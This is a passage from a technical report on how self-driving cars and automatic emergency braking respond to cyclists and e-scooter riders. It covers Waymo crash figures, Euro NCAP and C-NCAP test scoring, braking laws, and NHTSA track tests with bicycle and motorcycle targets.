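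Keeping further away from cyclists helps protect them if they fall, even if the car doesn't recognise the fall. A patent that Waymo received in June 2026, also in IPQwery's list, describes a method that calculates the smallest movement by a road user in the next lane that would probably cause a collision, then compares it with road users' past movements. If those past movements include falls, the comparison can justify leaving more room.

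In July 2026, a car making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then flew into the front of a Waymo. According to Waymo's report in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, the Waymo had already stopped, and the cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries. Recognising the fall would have changed nothing in this crash, but the bicycle and its rider moved separately, and software that tracks them as one object could lose one of them.

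In late August, a two-year-old girl fell on a crosswalk in San Francisco as a Waymo approached. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports her father's account that the car nearly ran her over and stopped within 13 feet (4 m). Waymo says it would not have hit her. Both accounts may be right, because a car can be under control and still stop frighteningly close to a child.

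### Injury crashes with cyclists

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had nine crashes with cyclists that caused an injury, 86% fewer than the 65 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

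The count of nine crashes comes from the reports that Waymo must file with NHTSA, and it includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. The human figure of 65 comes from police records and traffic counts for the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police.

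Waymo marks the reduction as statistically significant but gives no separate margin of error for cyclists. By the usual method for counts of rare events, nine crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 4.1 to 17.1. If the human figure of 65 is exact, the true reduction is between 74% and 94%. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human figure falls to 44 and the reduction to 80%, so the result does not depend on that estimate.

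*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), whose method Waymo still uses, had already found a significant reduction in crashes involving cyclists over 56.7 million miles. For crashes in general, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), published by the IIHS, an American institute funded by insurers, reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. It also calls for better federal monitoring of automated vehicles.

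The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and many people driving older cars. An attentive driver in a new car that brakes automatically for cyclists would be harder to beat. The comparison also does not adjust for the time of day.

The figures also leave out some crashes linked to blocked cycle lanes, because Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car. If a cyclist pulls out around a Waymo that is blocking the lane and another car hits them, the crash is not among the nine. The figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars seldom injure cyclists by hitting them, but they cannot settle the dispute about where the cars stop.

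## Which riders the ratings and laws cover

Makers of ordinary cars have to decide which riders their automatic braking should respond to, and at what speeds. Laws set a minimum, and safety ratings give carmakers a commercial reason to go further. Both specify the riders they cover by a test target, a speed and a path. The carmaker decides how far to protect a rider who fits none of these.

### How points shape a braking system

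A rating programme publishes its tests in advance and awards points for each. The points add up to a star rating that buyers see, so a carmaker can calculate what each extra ability is worth. According to *Fact Sheet 2 Tests Scores Weightings* (2023), Australia's ANCAP programme gave up to 6 points for automatic braking or steering for cyclists in 2018 and 2019, and up to 9 from 2020. A car could then earn 54 points for protecting vulnerable road users and needed 60% of them for five stars. A car that never braked for cyclists could still get 45 points, or 83%, so the points give carmakers a reason to add cyclist detection without making it compulsory.

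Individual tests can also influence which sensors a carmaker chooses. In one Euro NCAP test run, a car travels at 10 km/h while a cyclist crosses at 20 km/h. That cyclist stays 63° off the car's direction of travel, by the bearing formula given earlier. DENSO's widened camera, which covers 64° to each side, is just wide enough. A carmaker with a narrower camera may have to add sensors at the corners or accept a lower score.

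Rating programmes tighten their rules every few years so that carmakers keep improving. Cars that meet the 2024 rules of C-NCAP, China's rating programme, are likely to score about 8% lower under the 2027 rules, according to *New C-NCAP rules to ensure safer EV driving* (Cao, 2026).

### Euro NCAP's cyclist tests for cars

Euro NCAP's frontal-collision protocol, updated in July 2026, covers cars that drive into a cyclist. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions Protocol* (2026) covers cars that are moving off and car doors that open in front of a cyclist.

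| Situation | Car, km/h | Cyclist, km/h | What earns points | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing from the near side | 10 to 60 | 15 | Avoiding or slowing the impact | 1.25 |
| Crossing from the far side | 10 to 60 | 20 | Avoiding or slowing the impact | 1.25 |
| Crossing from behind an obstruction | 10 to 60 | 10 | Avoiding or slowing the impact | 2.5 |
| Riding ahead, automatic braking | 20 to 60 | 15 | Avoiding or slowing the impact | 2.5, shared with the next row |
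| Riding ahead, warning | 50 to 80 | 20 | Warning at least 1.7 s before impact | – |
| Car turning across the cyclist's path | 10 to 25 | 15 | No contact | 2.5 |
| Car moving off, cyclist hidden | From standstill | 10 to 20 | No contact | 3 |
| Door opening | Parked | 10 to 20 | Alerting the driver or holding the door shut in time | 2 |

The first six rows account for 10 of the 60 points for frontal collisions, and the last two for 5 of the 20 points for low-speed collisions.

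In the turning tests, the cyclist comes from the opposite direction or from behind. The tests include turns towards the kerb, but only at 10 km/h. Euro NCAP therefore already tests cars in a situation still marked "To be defined" in its truck protocol.

All the standard cyclist tests take place in daylight of more than 2,000 lux, on a dry track and without rain. Pedestrian tests, by contrast, require a car to brake both by day and at night for adults and children crossing the road and for adults walking along it.

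Results for crossing cyclists and cyclists riding ahead are graded by colour. From 60 km/h, avoiding the collision is green and earns full credit. An impact at up to 10 km/h is yellow and earns 75%, one at up to 20 km/h is orange (50%), and one at up to 30 km/h is brown (25%). Anything faster is red and earns nothing. Turning cars get no partial credit, presumably because they are slow enough to stop.

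The open crossings give the system plenty of time. In the near-side test, the cyclist rides in view at a steady speed for the last 17 m, which takes 4.1 seconds at 15 km/h. In many of Haus's 61 events, the cyclist was in view for far less time. The test with an obstruction is closer to those events, and Euro NCAP gives it twice as many points as either open crossing.

Tests that reward only braking could encourage systems that brake unnecessarily. Euro NCAP therefore requires a dossier from the manufacturer if a car slows by more than 35 km/h from a test speed of 40 km/h or more. The dossier must show that the system seldom brakes without reason in real traffic, and Euro NCAP may check this with runs in which the car should not brake.

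### Working out the score for a door

In Euro NCAP's door test, a bicycle target passes a parked car at a distance of 1 m, while a second car behind the first partly hides the cyclist. The test combines four gaps between the cars with three cycling speeds, making 12 cases. Someone operates the door handle when the cyclist is about two seconds away. A warning or a lock must start at least 1.7 seconds before the cyclist arrives, so the car has roughly 0.3 seconds to respond.

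| Response | Driver's door only | All doors on that side |
|---|---|---|
| Light near the side window, at least 2.3 s ahead | 0.25 | – |
| Warning by light and by sound or vibration | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Door stays shut until 0.4 s after the cyclist has passed | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The score is

score = sum of the credits × 2 points ÷ 12 cases.

Suppose the car can hold all its doors shut, but its rear sensor sits 0.2 m inside the line of the car's side. The parked car behind then blocks its view. By similar triangles, a cyclist riding 1 m out comes into view at

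distance behind the sensor = gap × (1 + 0.2) ÷ 0.2 = 6 × gap.

If the rear edge of the driver's door is 2.2 m ahead of the sensor, then to leave 1.7 seconds, the cyclist has to be at least 4.7 m from the door at that moment when riding at 10 km/h, 7.1 m at 15 km/h and 9.4 m at 20 km/h.

| Gap between the cars | Distance when the cyclist comes into view | 10 km/h | 15 km/h | 20 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
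| 0.5 m | 5.2 m | In time | Too late | Too late |
| 1.0 m | 8.2 m | In time | In time | Too late |
| 1.5 m | 11.2 m | In time | In time | In time |
| 2.0 m | 14.2 m | In time | In time | In time |

Nine of the twelve cases earn full credit and three earn none, so the score is 9 × 2 ÷ 12 = 1.5 points. If the car warned only at the driver's door, the same sensor would earn 0.75 points.

Euro NCAP is right to give more credit for holding the door shut than for a warning, because a warning depends on how quickly the person inside reacts. The credit for covering all doors also matters, since a rear passenger opened the door that Jenifer Hanki hit, according to her lawsuit.

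### The variations added in 2026

Euro NCAP calls its new variations "robustness layers". They change one detail of a standard test to find out whether the system still works. For cyclists, the variations that a laboratory can pick for a track test are:

- **Speed.** The crossing cyclist rides 5 km/h faster or 3 km/h slower.
- **Starting point.** The crossing cyclist starts a quarter closer to the point of impact. In turning tests, the cyclist's line moves half a metre to the side.
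- **Direction.** The cyclist crosses at an angle, usually turned by 20°.
- **Driver.** A person takes over from the robots that steer and control the accelerator, and drives without concentrating on the cyclist.

Other variations concern what the sensors can recognise, such as a different type of rider or bicycle, rain, fog, low sun, darkness and clutter beside the road. Manufacturers mostly use their own data from real traffic to support claims that their systems handle these variations, though Euro NCAP can ask for a track test of some of them.

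Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) describes how to set up such tests. A laboratory may put a lamp post or traffic light between the car and the cyclist's path, or park a dark SUV behind the cyclist. It may also replace the obstruction in the hidden-cyclist test with a wall. The corner of that wall is 3.25 m from the side of the car and 3.75 m from the cyclist's line. For a car 1.8 m wide with a sensor in the middle of its front, the cyclist is in view for

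time in view = 4.15 ÷ cyclist's speed + 3.75 ÷ car's speed,

with distances in metres and speeds in m/s. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h, a cyclist at the standard 10 km/h appears 1.8 seconds before impact. The example car has to decide to brake 1.07 seconds before impact, so it has about 0.7 seconds to detect, classify and track the cyclist. At 15 km/h, the cyclist appears 1.3 seconds before impact and the car has only 0.2 seconds. An e-scooter rider at 20 km/h would appear after the last moment at which the car could still stop. A good result in the standard test therefore reveals little about riders who come round a corner at normal cycling speed.

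The manufacturer first predicts the colour for every combination of speed and point of impact (30 for a near-side crossing). A laboratory then checks three of the standard combinations and two harder ones, all chosen at random. If only one of the three standard checks confirms the predictions, the car keeps a third of its standard points for that scenario when the manufacturer has supported its predictions with accepted simulations, and gets none when it offered no simulations.

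The laboratory also picks one variation per scenario at random and runs the standard checks with it. If the car does worse than predicted, that variation fails, but the laboratory repeats the run without it, and the car can still earn all its standard points. A manufacturer can therefore lose only the variation points if a variation fails, and these make up 1 of the 10 points for cyclists in frontal collisions. The standard tests are worth 8 points and the harder combinations 1.

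Each variation is worth very little by itself:

points for one variation = points for variations in that scenario ÷ number of variations that apply.

For a near-side crossing, this is 0.125 ÷ 10 = 0.0125 points. Over all the frontal scenarios, a carmaker gains about 0.11 points for showing that its system can detect cyclists in the dark, while the night tests for pedestrians are worth almost 3.4 points. A carmaker who follows the points will put far more effort into detecting pedestrians at night than cyclists.

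### E-scooters and seated scooters

Euro NCAP has no track test with an e-scooter rider. Under the 2026 rules, one could appear only in the variation for a different type of cyclist, where the protocol's example is a "Powered Standing Scooter". Recognising e-scooter riders is therefore worth about 0.11 points out of 60.

Manufacturers can meet the requirement with little evidence. Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) requires at least three video clips, each three to five seconds long, in which the system classifies such road users. The form also has fields for detection rates and false activations, but Euro NCAP sets no minimum and does not expect manufacturers to fill in every field. It wants to know whether they have made a reasonable effort to test the system.

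The manufacturer also has to declare that the car uses the same strategy to avoid colliding with an e-scooter as with a bicycle. That suits an e-scooter's speed but not its braking. In the Chalmers experiments, the light e-scooter's braking was much weaker than the bicycle's. A system that waits to see whether a rider will stop should allow for that difference, and three clips of correct classification do not show whether it does.

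Seated scooters are covered slightly better in Europe because Euro NCAP has a test target for motorcyclists. Mopeds, the slowest class of powered two-wheeler, count as a variation of that target that manufacturers can support with their own data. The motorcycle manufacturers' association ACEM (2022) welcomed the recognition of motorcycle and scooter riders as vulnerable road users in Euro NCAP's plans up to 2030 (Euro NCAP, 2022). Since ACEM represents motorcycle makers, it presumably meant seated scooters. The 2026 protocols still have no target for either seated or standing scooters.

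China's C-NCAP, by contrast, tested scooters before bicycles. CATARC, the research centre that runs the programme, explains in *中国自動車安全評価規程(C-NCAP)の紹介* (2025) that electric two-wheelers are very popular in China and often involved in crashes. It collected the dimensions of dozens of Chinese models and developed two targets for its 2024 tests, a scooter and an electric bicycle.

The name of the scooter target is misleading, because the target represents a light motorcycle. 4activeSystems' *4activeMC (C-NCAP E-Scooter)* (2024) advertises an approved "E-scooter" target with a seat 76 cm above the ground, a wheelbase of 1.21 m and wheels 40 cm across. A carmaker can therefore truthfully claim that its system passed C-NCAP's e-scooter test without having tested it on someone riding a stand-up scooter.

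C-NCAP will add bicycles, tricycles and young children from 1 July 2027, according to CATARC's *English Version of C-NCAP (2027) Released* (2026). C-NCAP will also introduce tests with several road users at once, targets that change speed, and simulated rain and fog. In the 2025 plans, the scooter could travel at up to 50 km/h, the tricycle at 30, the electric bicycle at 25 and the ordinary bicycle at 15.

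| | Euro NCAP, 2026 | C-NCAP, 2024 rules | C-NCAP, from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Track test | No | Track test |
| Electric bicycle | No separate target | Track test | Track test |
| Seated scooter | Manufacturer's data, for mopeds | Track test | Track test |
| Standing e-scooter | Manufacturer's data | No | No |

Neither C-NCAP nor Euro NCAP has a test target that combines an e-scooter rider's outline and speed. C-NCAP's electric bicycle comes closest in speed, and Euro NCAP's pedestrian comes closest in outline.

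### What the law requires

In Europe, UN Regulation 152 sets the minimum technical requirements for automatic braking in cars and vans. It first covered vehicles and pedestrians, and a later amendment added bicycles crossing in front of the car at up to 15 km/h. The EU's General Safety Regulation made automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists compulsory on new car models from July 2024 and on all new cars from July 2026. The law mentions cyclists but not e-scooter riders, and the 15 km/h limit is below the typical cycling speed in Haus's calculations.

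In *Euro NCAP* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, calls on the European Commission to use the 2026 rating protocols as a blueprint when it next revises the General Safety Regulation, because voluntary ratings "are not a substitute for legislation". The argument is strongest for cheap cars, whose buyers may care more about price than about a fifth star.

The United States has no such requirement for cyclists. In 2024, NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires automatic braking for vehicles and pedestrians. Bell explains that the agency left out bicycles and motorcycles because it thought the research on how well the systems respond to them was too immature. As adopted, the standard applies to most new cars from September 2029. Carmakers' main trade association asked a federal court in January 2025 to overturn it.

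A bill in Congress, the Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act, would close the gap by requiring new cars to have automatic braking that detects cyclists, motorcyclists and other vulnerable road users. That wording could include e-scooter riders, but that would depend on the tests NHTSA then wrote. The bill is named after a 17-year-old racing cyclist whom a driver killed near Boulder, Colorado, in 2023. Yvette Clarke and Joe Neguse introduced it in the House of Representatives on 4 February 2026, and a subcommittee approved it a few days later. In March, the House Energy and Commerce Committee was considering including it in that year's transport funding bill.

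Even if the bill passes, cyclists may wait years for its benefits. Congress ordered the existing braking standard in 2021, NHTSA adopted it in 2024, and it takes effect in 2029. Some carmakers already offer cyclist detection voluntarily. General Motors, for example, offers automatic braking for cyclists ahead on certain models, and a side alert that is also meant to prevent collisions with opening doors.

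China will make automatic braking compulsory on cars and light trucks from 1 January 2028. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that the standard requires systems to detect crossing targets at 20 to 60 km/h. Its account mentions vehicles and pedestrians but not two-wheelers. If the standard also leaves them out, that would be a striking omission, because two-wheelers are so common in China. More than 60% of passenger cars sold in the country in 2025 already had automatic braking.

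### Fixed tests and tuning to the test

The order of events in Europe supports the use of fixed tests. Euro NCAP began testing automatic braking for cyclists in 2018, six years before the EU required it on new models. In 2024, NHTSA still considered the research too immature for a rule, although carmakers had been designing systems for Euro NCAP's cyclist target for years. The ratings were not the only cause of progress, since camera technology was improving anyway, but they gave manufacturers a defined problem and a reward for solving it when no law did.

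Fixed tests also make cars comparable, because any difference in results comes from the cars. Robots keep the car within 5 cm of its planned path and the bicycle target within 0.5 km/h of its set speed. James Buck of the test company HORIBA MIRA explains in Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up* that a robot can repeat a manoeuvre a hundred times, which a human driver cannot.

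The same precision lets engineers design for the test. If they know that a cyclist will cross at exactly 15 km/h, at a right angle and with nothing else nearby, they can set the system to brake readily for that pattern and less readily for others. Adriano Palao, who manages driver-assistance testing at Euro NCAP, told Auto Express that some manufacturers had done this. When his team shifted a car slightly to one side or put another car beside the target, the effect on performance was "tremendous". He said other manufacturers consistently design for real traffic. Palao has an interest in justifying the new rules, but he is also admitting that some of his programme's earlier scores were too generous.

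Tuning can also fail when a system moves to another country. Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *Research on AEB Performance Improvement Method of Electric Two-Wheelers in Accident Scene* that most carmakers develop their active-safety software to Euro NCAP's criteria, which causes problems in some Chinese traffic situations. They work for FAW-Volkswagen, a joint venture that sells a European company's cars in China, so they are well placed to know. Electric scooters commonly travel at 40 km/h in Chinese cities, twice as fast as any cyclist in Euro NCAP's standard tests.

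The 2026 variations only partly address the problem. A system tuned to the standard cases can fail every variation and still earn 9 of the 10 points for cyclists in frontal collisions. Euro NCAP has good reason to start cautiously, since a variation with a human driver is harder to repeat, and a manufacturer could fairly object to losing a star over one unlucky run. But some of the variations are small and just as repeatable as the standard test. If a result changes from green to red when the cyclist rides 5 km/h faster, Euro NCAP could deduct standard points as well, because the standard result has misled buyers about how the car responds to cyclists.

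## US government track tests with bicycle targets

US law does not require cars to brake automatically for cyclists, but NHTSA has tested how well some cars do so. For *An Evaluation of Light-Vehicle Automatic Emergency Brake System Responses* (2026), Forkenbrock, Zeits and colleagues drove four cars towards soft bicycle and motorcycle targets in the same lane. They adapted the tests from the federal braking standard, FMVSS 127, which uses a dummy car in its own rear-end crash tests.

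### Cars, scenarios and stopping rules

| Car | Forward sensors | Bicycle targets used |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Subaru Crosstrek | Three cameras, two of them a stereo pair | 4active |
| 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid | One camera and radar | 4active |
| 2024 Cadillac Lyriq | One camera and radar | 4active and AB Dynamics |
| 2024 Tesla Model 3 | Two cameras | 4active and AB Dynamics |

One of the two targets comes from the Austrian company 4activeSystems and the other from the British company AB Dynamics. The AB Dynamics target was not available when the Subaru and the Toyota were tested.

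There were three scenarios:

- **Stopped bicycle.** The car approaches at 10 km/h, then at 20, and so on up to 80.
- **Moving bicycle.** The bicycle travels at 20 km/h and the car at 40 to 80.
- **Braking bicycle.** The car follows at the bicycle's speed, either 20 or 30 km/h, with a gap of 12 or 40 m. The bicycle then brakes to a stop at 0.3 g (2.9 m/s²), a little more gently than the cyclists in the Chalmers experiments did on a sudden command.

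In each scenario, the bicycle was lined up with either the middle of the car or a point a quarter of the car's width in from its right side. On a car 1.8 m wide, that point is 45 cm to the right of the middle.

The test driver released the accelerator within half a second of the collision warning and never touched the brake. The warnings were set to come as late as possible, except in the Cadillac, which the team mistakenly left on its earliest setting for the bicycle tests. That may have helped the Cadillac slightly, because its driver released the accelerator sooner.

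The conditions were easy for the sensors. All runs took place in daylight above 2,000 lux, without rain or fog, and with no other object within a lane's width of the car's path. The car always approached the bicycle from behind on a parallel path, so the results don't cover bicycles crossing in front of the car. No target represented an e-scooter rider.

The team limited collisions because they damage the targets. It planned five runs per condition for the Subaru and the Toyota, and ended a scenario after three collisions, or after the first run if the car hit the target without losing at least half its speed. It planned only two runs for the Cadillac and the Tesla, with a third if the car hit the target after losing at least half its speed. Another collision in the third run ended the scenario. The team sometimes broke these rules and went on to a higher speed, but a missing result at high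 speed generally means that the car had already failed at a lower one.

### How a target imitates a rider to radar

A soft target has to return about as much of a radar's signal as a real bicycle and rider. Engineers measure this as the radar cross section, the cross-sectional area of a metal sphere that would return an equally strong echo. They usually give it in decibels:

radar cross section in decibels = 10 · log₁₀(area ÷ 1 m²).

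An increase of 10 decibels means the echo is ten times as strong at the same distance. The echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so at twice the distance it is a sixteenth as strong, and measurements have to be corrected for distance.

An international standard for bicycle targets, ISO 19206-4, sets an upper and a lower limit for the radar cross section at each distance, based on real bicycles. Forkenbrock and colleagues moved two car radars, one made by Bosch and one by Continental, towards the back of each new target, from 100 m to 5 m away. They repeated this with the radars at heights of 23, 48 and 90 cm, because some of the signal bounces off the road on its way. The bounced signal travels further than the direct one by about

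extra distance = 2 × radar height × target height ÷ distance to the target.

With the radar at 48 cm and a reflecting part of the bicycle at 80 cm, a signal that bounces off the road travels 19 mm farther than the direct signal at a distance of 40 m. The wavelength is only 3.9 mm, so moving the radar about 4 m closer changes this extra distance by half a wavelength, enough to make two signals that had reinforced each other cancel out. Measuring from several heights keeps testers from mistaking these swings in signal strength for a property of the target.

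The bicycle standard does not specify how many of the measurements must fall within its limits, so the team borrowed a 92% threshold from the standards for car and motorcycle targets. Of 18 results, 14 reached that threshold, and the lowest was 87.3%. The 4active bicycles sometimes reflected too strongly at close range, while the AB Dynamics bicycles occasionally reflected too weakly from further away.

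Reassembling a target could also change its echo. The team measured one AB Dynamics bicycle three times in a day, taking it apart and rebuilding it between measurements. The share within the limits was 91.9%, 99.3% and 100% with the Bosch radar, but 100%, 95.4% and 90.5% with the Continental. The least realistic assembly was therefore the first according to the Bosch data and the third according to the Continental data. Two laboratories using the same model of target may be testing cars against bicycles with slightly different echoes.

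These measurements do not cover the effects of movement. The standard also calls for the small shifts in radar frequency (micro-Doppler) that turning wheels and pedalling legs produce. The team adjusted the bicycles' wheels to touch the road lightly and roll at the right speed, but did not check the resulting radar signal.

### Results by car

The table gives the number of collisions and the number of runs, with both targets and both positions combined.

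| | Subaru | Toyota | Cadillac | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped bicycle, car at 10 to 50 km/h | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 40 | 9 of 25 |
| Stopped bicycle, 60 km/h | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 9 | – |
| Stopped bicycle, 70 km/h | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 7 | – |
| Stopped bicycle, 80 km/h | 6 of 6 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 2 | – |
| Moving bicycle, 40 to 60 km/h | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
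| Moving bicycle, 70 and 80 km/h | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 16 | 8 of 10 |
| Braking bicycle, gap of 12 m | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 18 | 6 of 17 |
| Braking bicycle, gap of 40 m | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The Toyota did best. In the 80 km/h test with a stopped bicycle, it collided three times but had slowed to 3.0, 8.5 and 10.0 km/h by impact. The Subaru hit the bicycle at 25 to 38 km/h in the same test, and the Cadillac at 42 and 49 km/h. According to the owners' manuals, all four systems work at 80 km/h.

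The Subaru's results also show that a car can brake reliably for a bicycle ahead without radar, at least in good light. The Tesla also relied on cameras alone but did much worse, so the lack of radar does not explain the difference between the two cars. The Subaru's stereo cameras can measure distance by comparing two views, but the study does not show how much that contributed.

The Tesla's results with a stopped bicycle varied with the target and its position:

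| Car's speed | 4active, middle | AB Dynamics, middle | 4active, right | AB Dynamics, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| 20 km/h | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 30 km/h | – | 0 of 2 | – | 1 of 1 |
| 40 km/h | – | 0 of 2 | – | – |
| 50 km/h | – | 1 of 1 | – | – |

The Tesla did worse overall when the bicycle was on the right. The study doesn't explain why, but the system may delay braking while the driver could still steer around the bicycle. It would then brake later for an off-centre bicycle, which takes less steering to avoid. The Tesla's impact speeds were 10 km/h or less in the runs at 10 and 20 km/h, but rose to 18 km/h at a test speed of 30 km/h and 28 km/h at 50 km/h.

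### Late braking after a warning

All four cars gave a collision warning in every run, so they detected the target each time. In the runs where a car hit the target, it had braked too late, too weakly or not at all.

For a stopped bicycle, the time needed for braking is

time needed = speed ÷ (2 × deceleration).

The next table compares this, for a deceleration of 9 m/s², with the average time to collision when each car's braking reached 0.25 g. It covers the runs with the bicycle in the middle. All figures are in seconds.

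| Car's speed | Needed | Toyota | Subaru | Cadillac | Tesla, AB Dynamics target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 40 km/h | 0.62 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 50 km/h | 0.77 | 1.12 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 0.48 |
| 60 km/h | 0.93 | 1.28 | 1.16 | 1.15 | – |
| 70 km/h | 1.08 | 1.47 | 1.17 | 1.10 | – |
| 80 km/h | 1.23 | 1.61 | 1.19 | – | – |

The time a car needs to stop grows in proportion to its speed. The Toyota began braking earlier as its speed rose. The Subaru's timing hardly changed above 60 km/h, so by 80 km/h it had no margin left. The Tesla braked later at 50 km/h than at 40 km/h.

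A car needs somewhat more time than the formula gives, because its brakes take time to build up force. At 80 km/h, the Toyota avoided the bicycle in all seven runs where braking began at least 1.6 seconds before impact and hit it in the three where braking began later. In one of those three, braking began only about 0.02 seconds later. At this speed, a timing difference smaller than the normal variation between runs can determine whether the car hits the bicycle.

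A car can detect a rider well before it brakes. As the Tesla approached a moving bicycle at 80 km/h, it warned the driver 2.9 seconds before impact but did not brake until about 0.7 seconds before. The closing speed was 60 km/h, so it needed to start braking at least 0.93 seconds before impact to avoid a collision. It hit the bicycle at a relative speed of 15 km/h in one run and 19 km/h in the other. A driver who responded to the warning within about two seconds and braked hard could have avoided both collisions.

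### Moving and braking bicycles

Cars handled a moving bicycle better than a stopped one, even at the same closing speed. The Cadillac hit the AB Dynamics bicycle in two of five runs when the bicycle was stopped and the car was travelling at 60 km/h, but never when the bicycle was moving at 20 km/h and the car at 80 km/h. At a closing speed of 20 km/h, the Tesla warned 2.6 to 4.8 seconds before impact if the bicycle was moving, but only 1.0 to 1.4 seconds before if it was stopped.

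That early warning makes the Tesla's automatic braking look better than it is. In six of the 24 runs in which the car avoided a moving bicycle at up to 60 km/h, its deceleration never reached 0.25 g, the study's threshold for automatic braking. The driver had lifted off the accelerator, which slows an electric car because its motor recovers energy. In one of these runs, at a closing speed of 40 km/h, the warning came 4.9 seconds before the car would have hit the bicycle. Even if the driver took half a second to lift off, an average deceleration of 0.13 g was enough to avoid a collision. The car would not have slowed this way if the driver had ignored the warning and kept pressing the accelerator.

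When the bicycle braked ahead of it, the Tesla hit the target in six of nine runs at 20 km/h with the shorter gap, but in none of eight at 30 km/h. It began braking only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds before the projected impact at 20 km/h, compared with 1.1 to 2.1 seconds at 30 km/h. The slower test should be easier, because a bicycle braking at 0.3 g from 20 km/h travels another 5 m, giving the car 17 m to stop.

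The Cadillac failed at 30 km/h instead. In its two worst runs, it braked about 0.3 seconds before impact and hit the 4active bicycle at 18 and 19 km/h. In another run under the same conditions, it braked 0.86 seconds before it would have hit the bicycle and avoided it. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that a system will work the next time.

### Differences between the two targets

Only the Cadillac and the Tesla were tested with both bicycles, and neither bicycle was consistently harder for the cars. The Tesla did better with the AB Dynamics bicycle than with the 4active one when the bicycle was stopped in the middle of the car's path, but worse when it was braking from 20 km/h. The Cadillac hit only the AB Dynamics bicycle at 60 km/h in the tests with a stopped bicycle, and only the 4active one in the tests with a braking bicycle. Forkenbrock and colleagues attribute the differences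 to particular combinations of car and test, but the reasons are unknown.

Radar reflections cannot explain the Tesla's results, because it had no forward radar. Its cameras may have responded to differences in appearance, but chance may also have played a large part. At 20 km/h, with the bicycle in the middle, the Tesla hit the 4active target in two of three runs and the AB Dynamics target in neither of two. If the make of target had no effect, there would still be a 30% chance that both collisions fell among the three 4active runs:

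(3 × 2) ÷ (5 × 4) = 0.30.

The stopping rules made the difference between the Tesla's results with the two bicycles look larger. The team ended the 4active series at 20 km/h but continued the other to 50 km/h, so the Tesla appears to handle the 4active bicycle only at 10 km/h and the other at up to 40 km/h. How it would have performed with the 4active bicycle at 30 or 40 km/h is unknown.

A car that hits the target half the time has a 25% chance of avoiding it in two runs in a row and a 3% chance in five. The Subaru's and Toyota's collision-free results are therefore stronger evidence than the Cadillac's. The team did not test for statistical significance because there were so few runs, and NHTSA warns against drawing conclusions about the safety of particular models. The Tesla ran software from 2024, and later updates could have changed its behaviour.

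A car that passes a rating programme's test with one approved target may therefore fail with another, even if both targets meet the same standard. A real cyclist may differ from both targets more than the targets differ from each other. If the programme tested with two makes of target, carmakers would find it harder to tune a system to one of them, but telling a real difference from chance would take more than two runs with each.

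The study also weakens NHTSA's earlier argument that the research was too immature to include bicycles in its braking standard. Forkenbrock and colleagues conclude that laboratories can perform these tests accurately and consistently. Most collisions did little or no damage to the cars, and damage to the bicycle targets was usually limited to spokes and rear wheels, although some fast impacts destroyed a whole target. These results support adding bicycles to the standard's rear-end tests, but the researchers did not run crossing tests.

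### Motorcycle targets and ratings

The team tested all four cars with each of two makes of motorcycle target in the same three scenarios. When the motorcycle was moving at 20 km/h, the pattern was the same as for bicycles. Three cars avoided every collision at speeds up to 80 km/h, and the Tesla did so up to 60 km/h. When the motorcycle was stopped, the Tesla avoided every collision up to 20 km/h but hit the target in seven of ten runs at 30 km/h.

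A car that brakes well for one kind of two-wheeler may do worse with the other. The table gives the share of runs in which each car avoided a stopped target:

| | Bicycle, 70 km/h | Motorcycle, 70 km/h | Bicycle, 80 km/h | Motorcycle, 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 15 |
| Subaru | 8 of 10 | 1 of 13 | 0 of 6 | – |
| Cadillac | 4 of 7 | 8 of 9 | 0 of 2 | 7 of 11 |

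The Subaru also failed one of the easiest tests. It drove into a stopped 4active motorcycle target at about 10 km/h, almost without slowing, in all three runs with the target towards the left side of the car. It avoided the AB Dynamics motorcycle target in the same position in all five runs.

The Toyota had the most severe failures. When it followed the AB Dynamics motorcycle at 50 km/h with a gap of 40 m, and the motorcycle braked, the Toyota hit it in five of 16 runs, each time at more than 47 km/h. It avoided the 4active motorcycle in all 20 equivalent runs. If the make of target had no effect, the chance that all five collisions would involve the AB Dynamics motorcycle would be about 1%. But the study made dozens of comparisons, so one such result could easily occur by chance. One known difference between the targets is that the 4active motorcycle imitates turning wheels with two motors,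 which kept running at the original speed while the target braked, whereas the AB Dynamics wheels rolled on the road. It is unknown whether the Toyota's radar responded to this difference.

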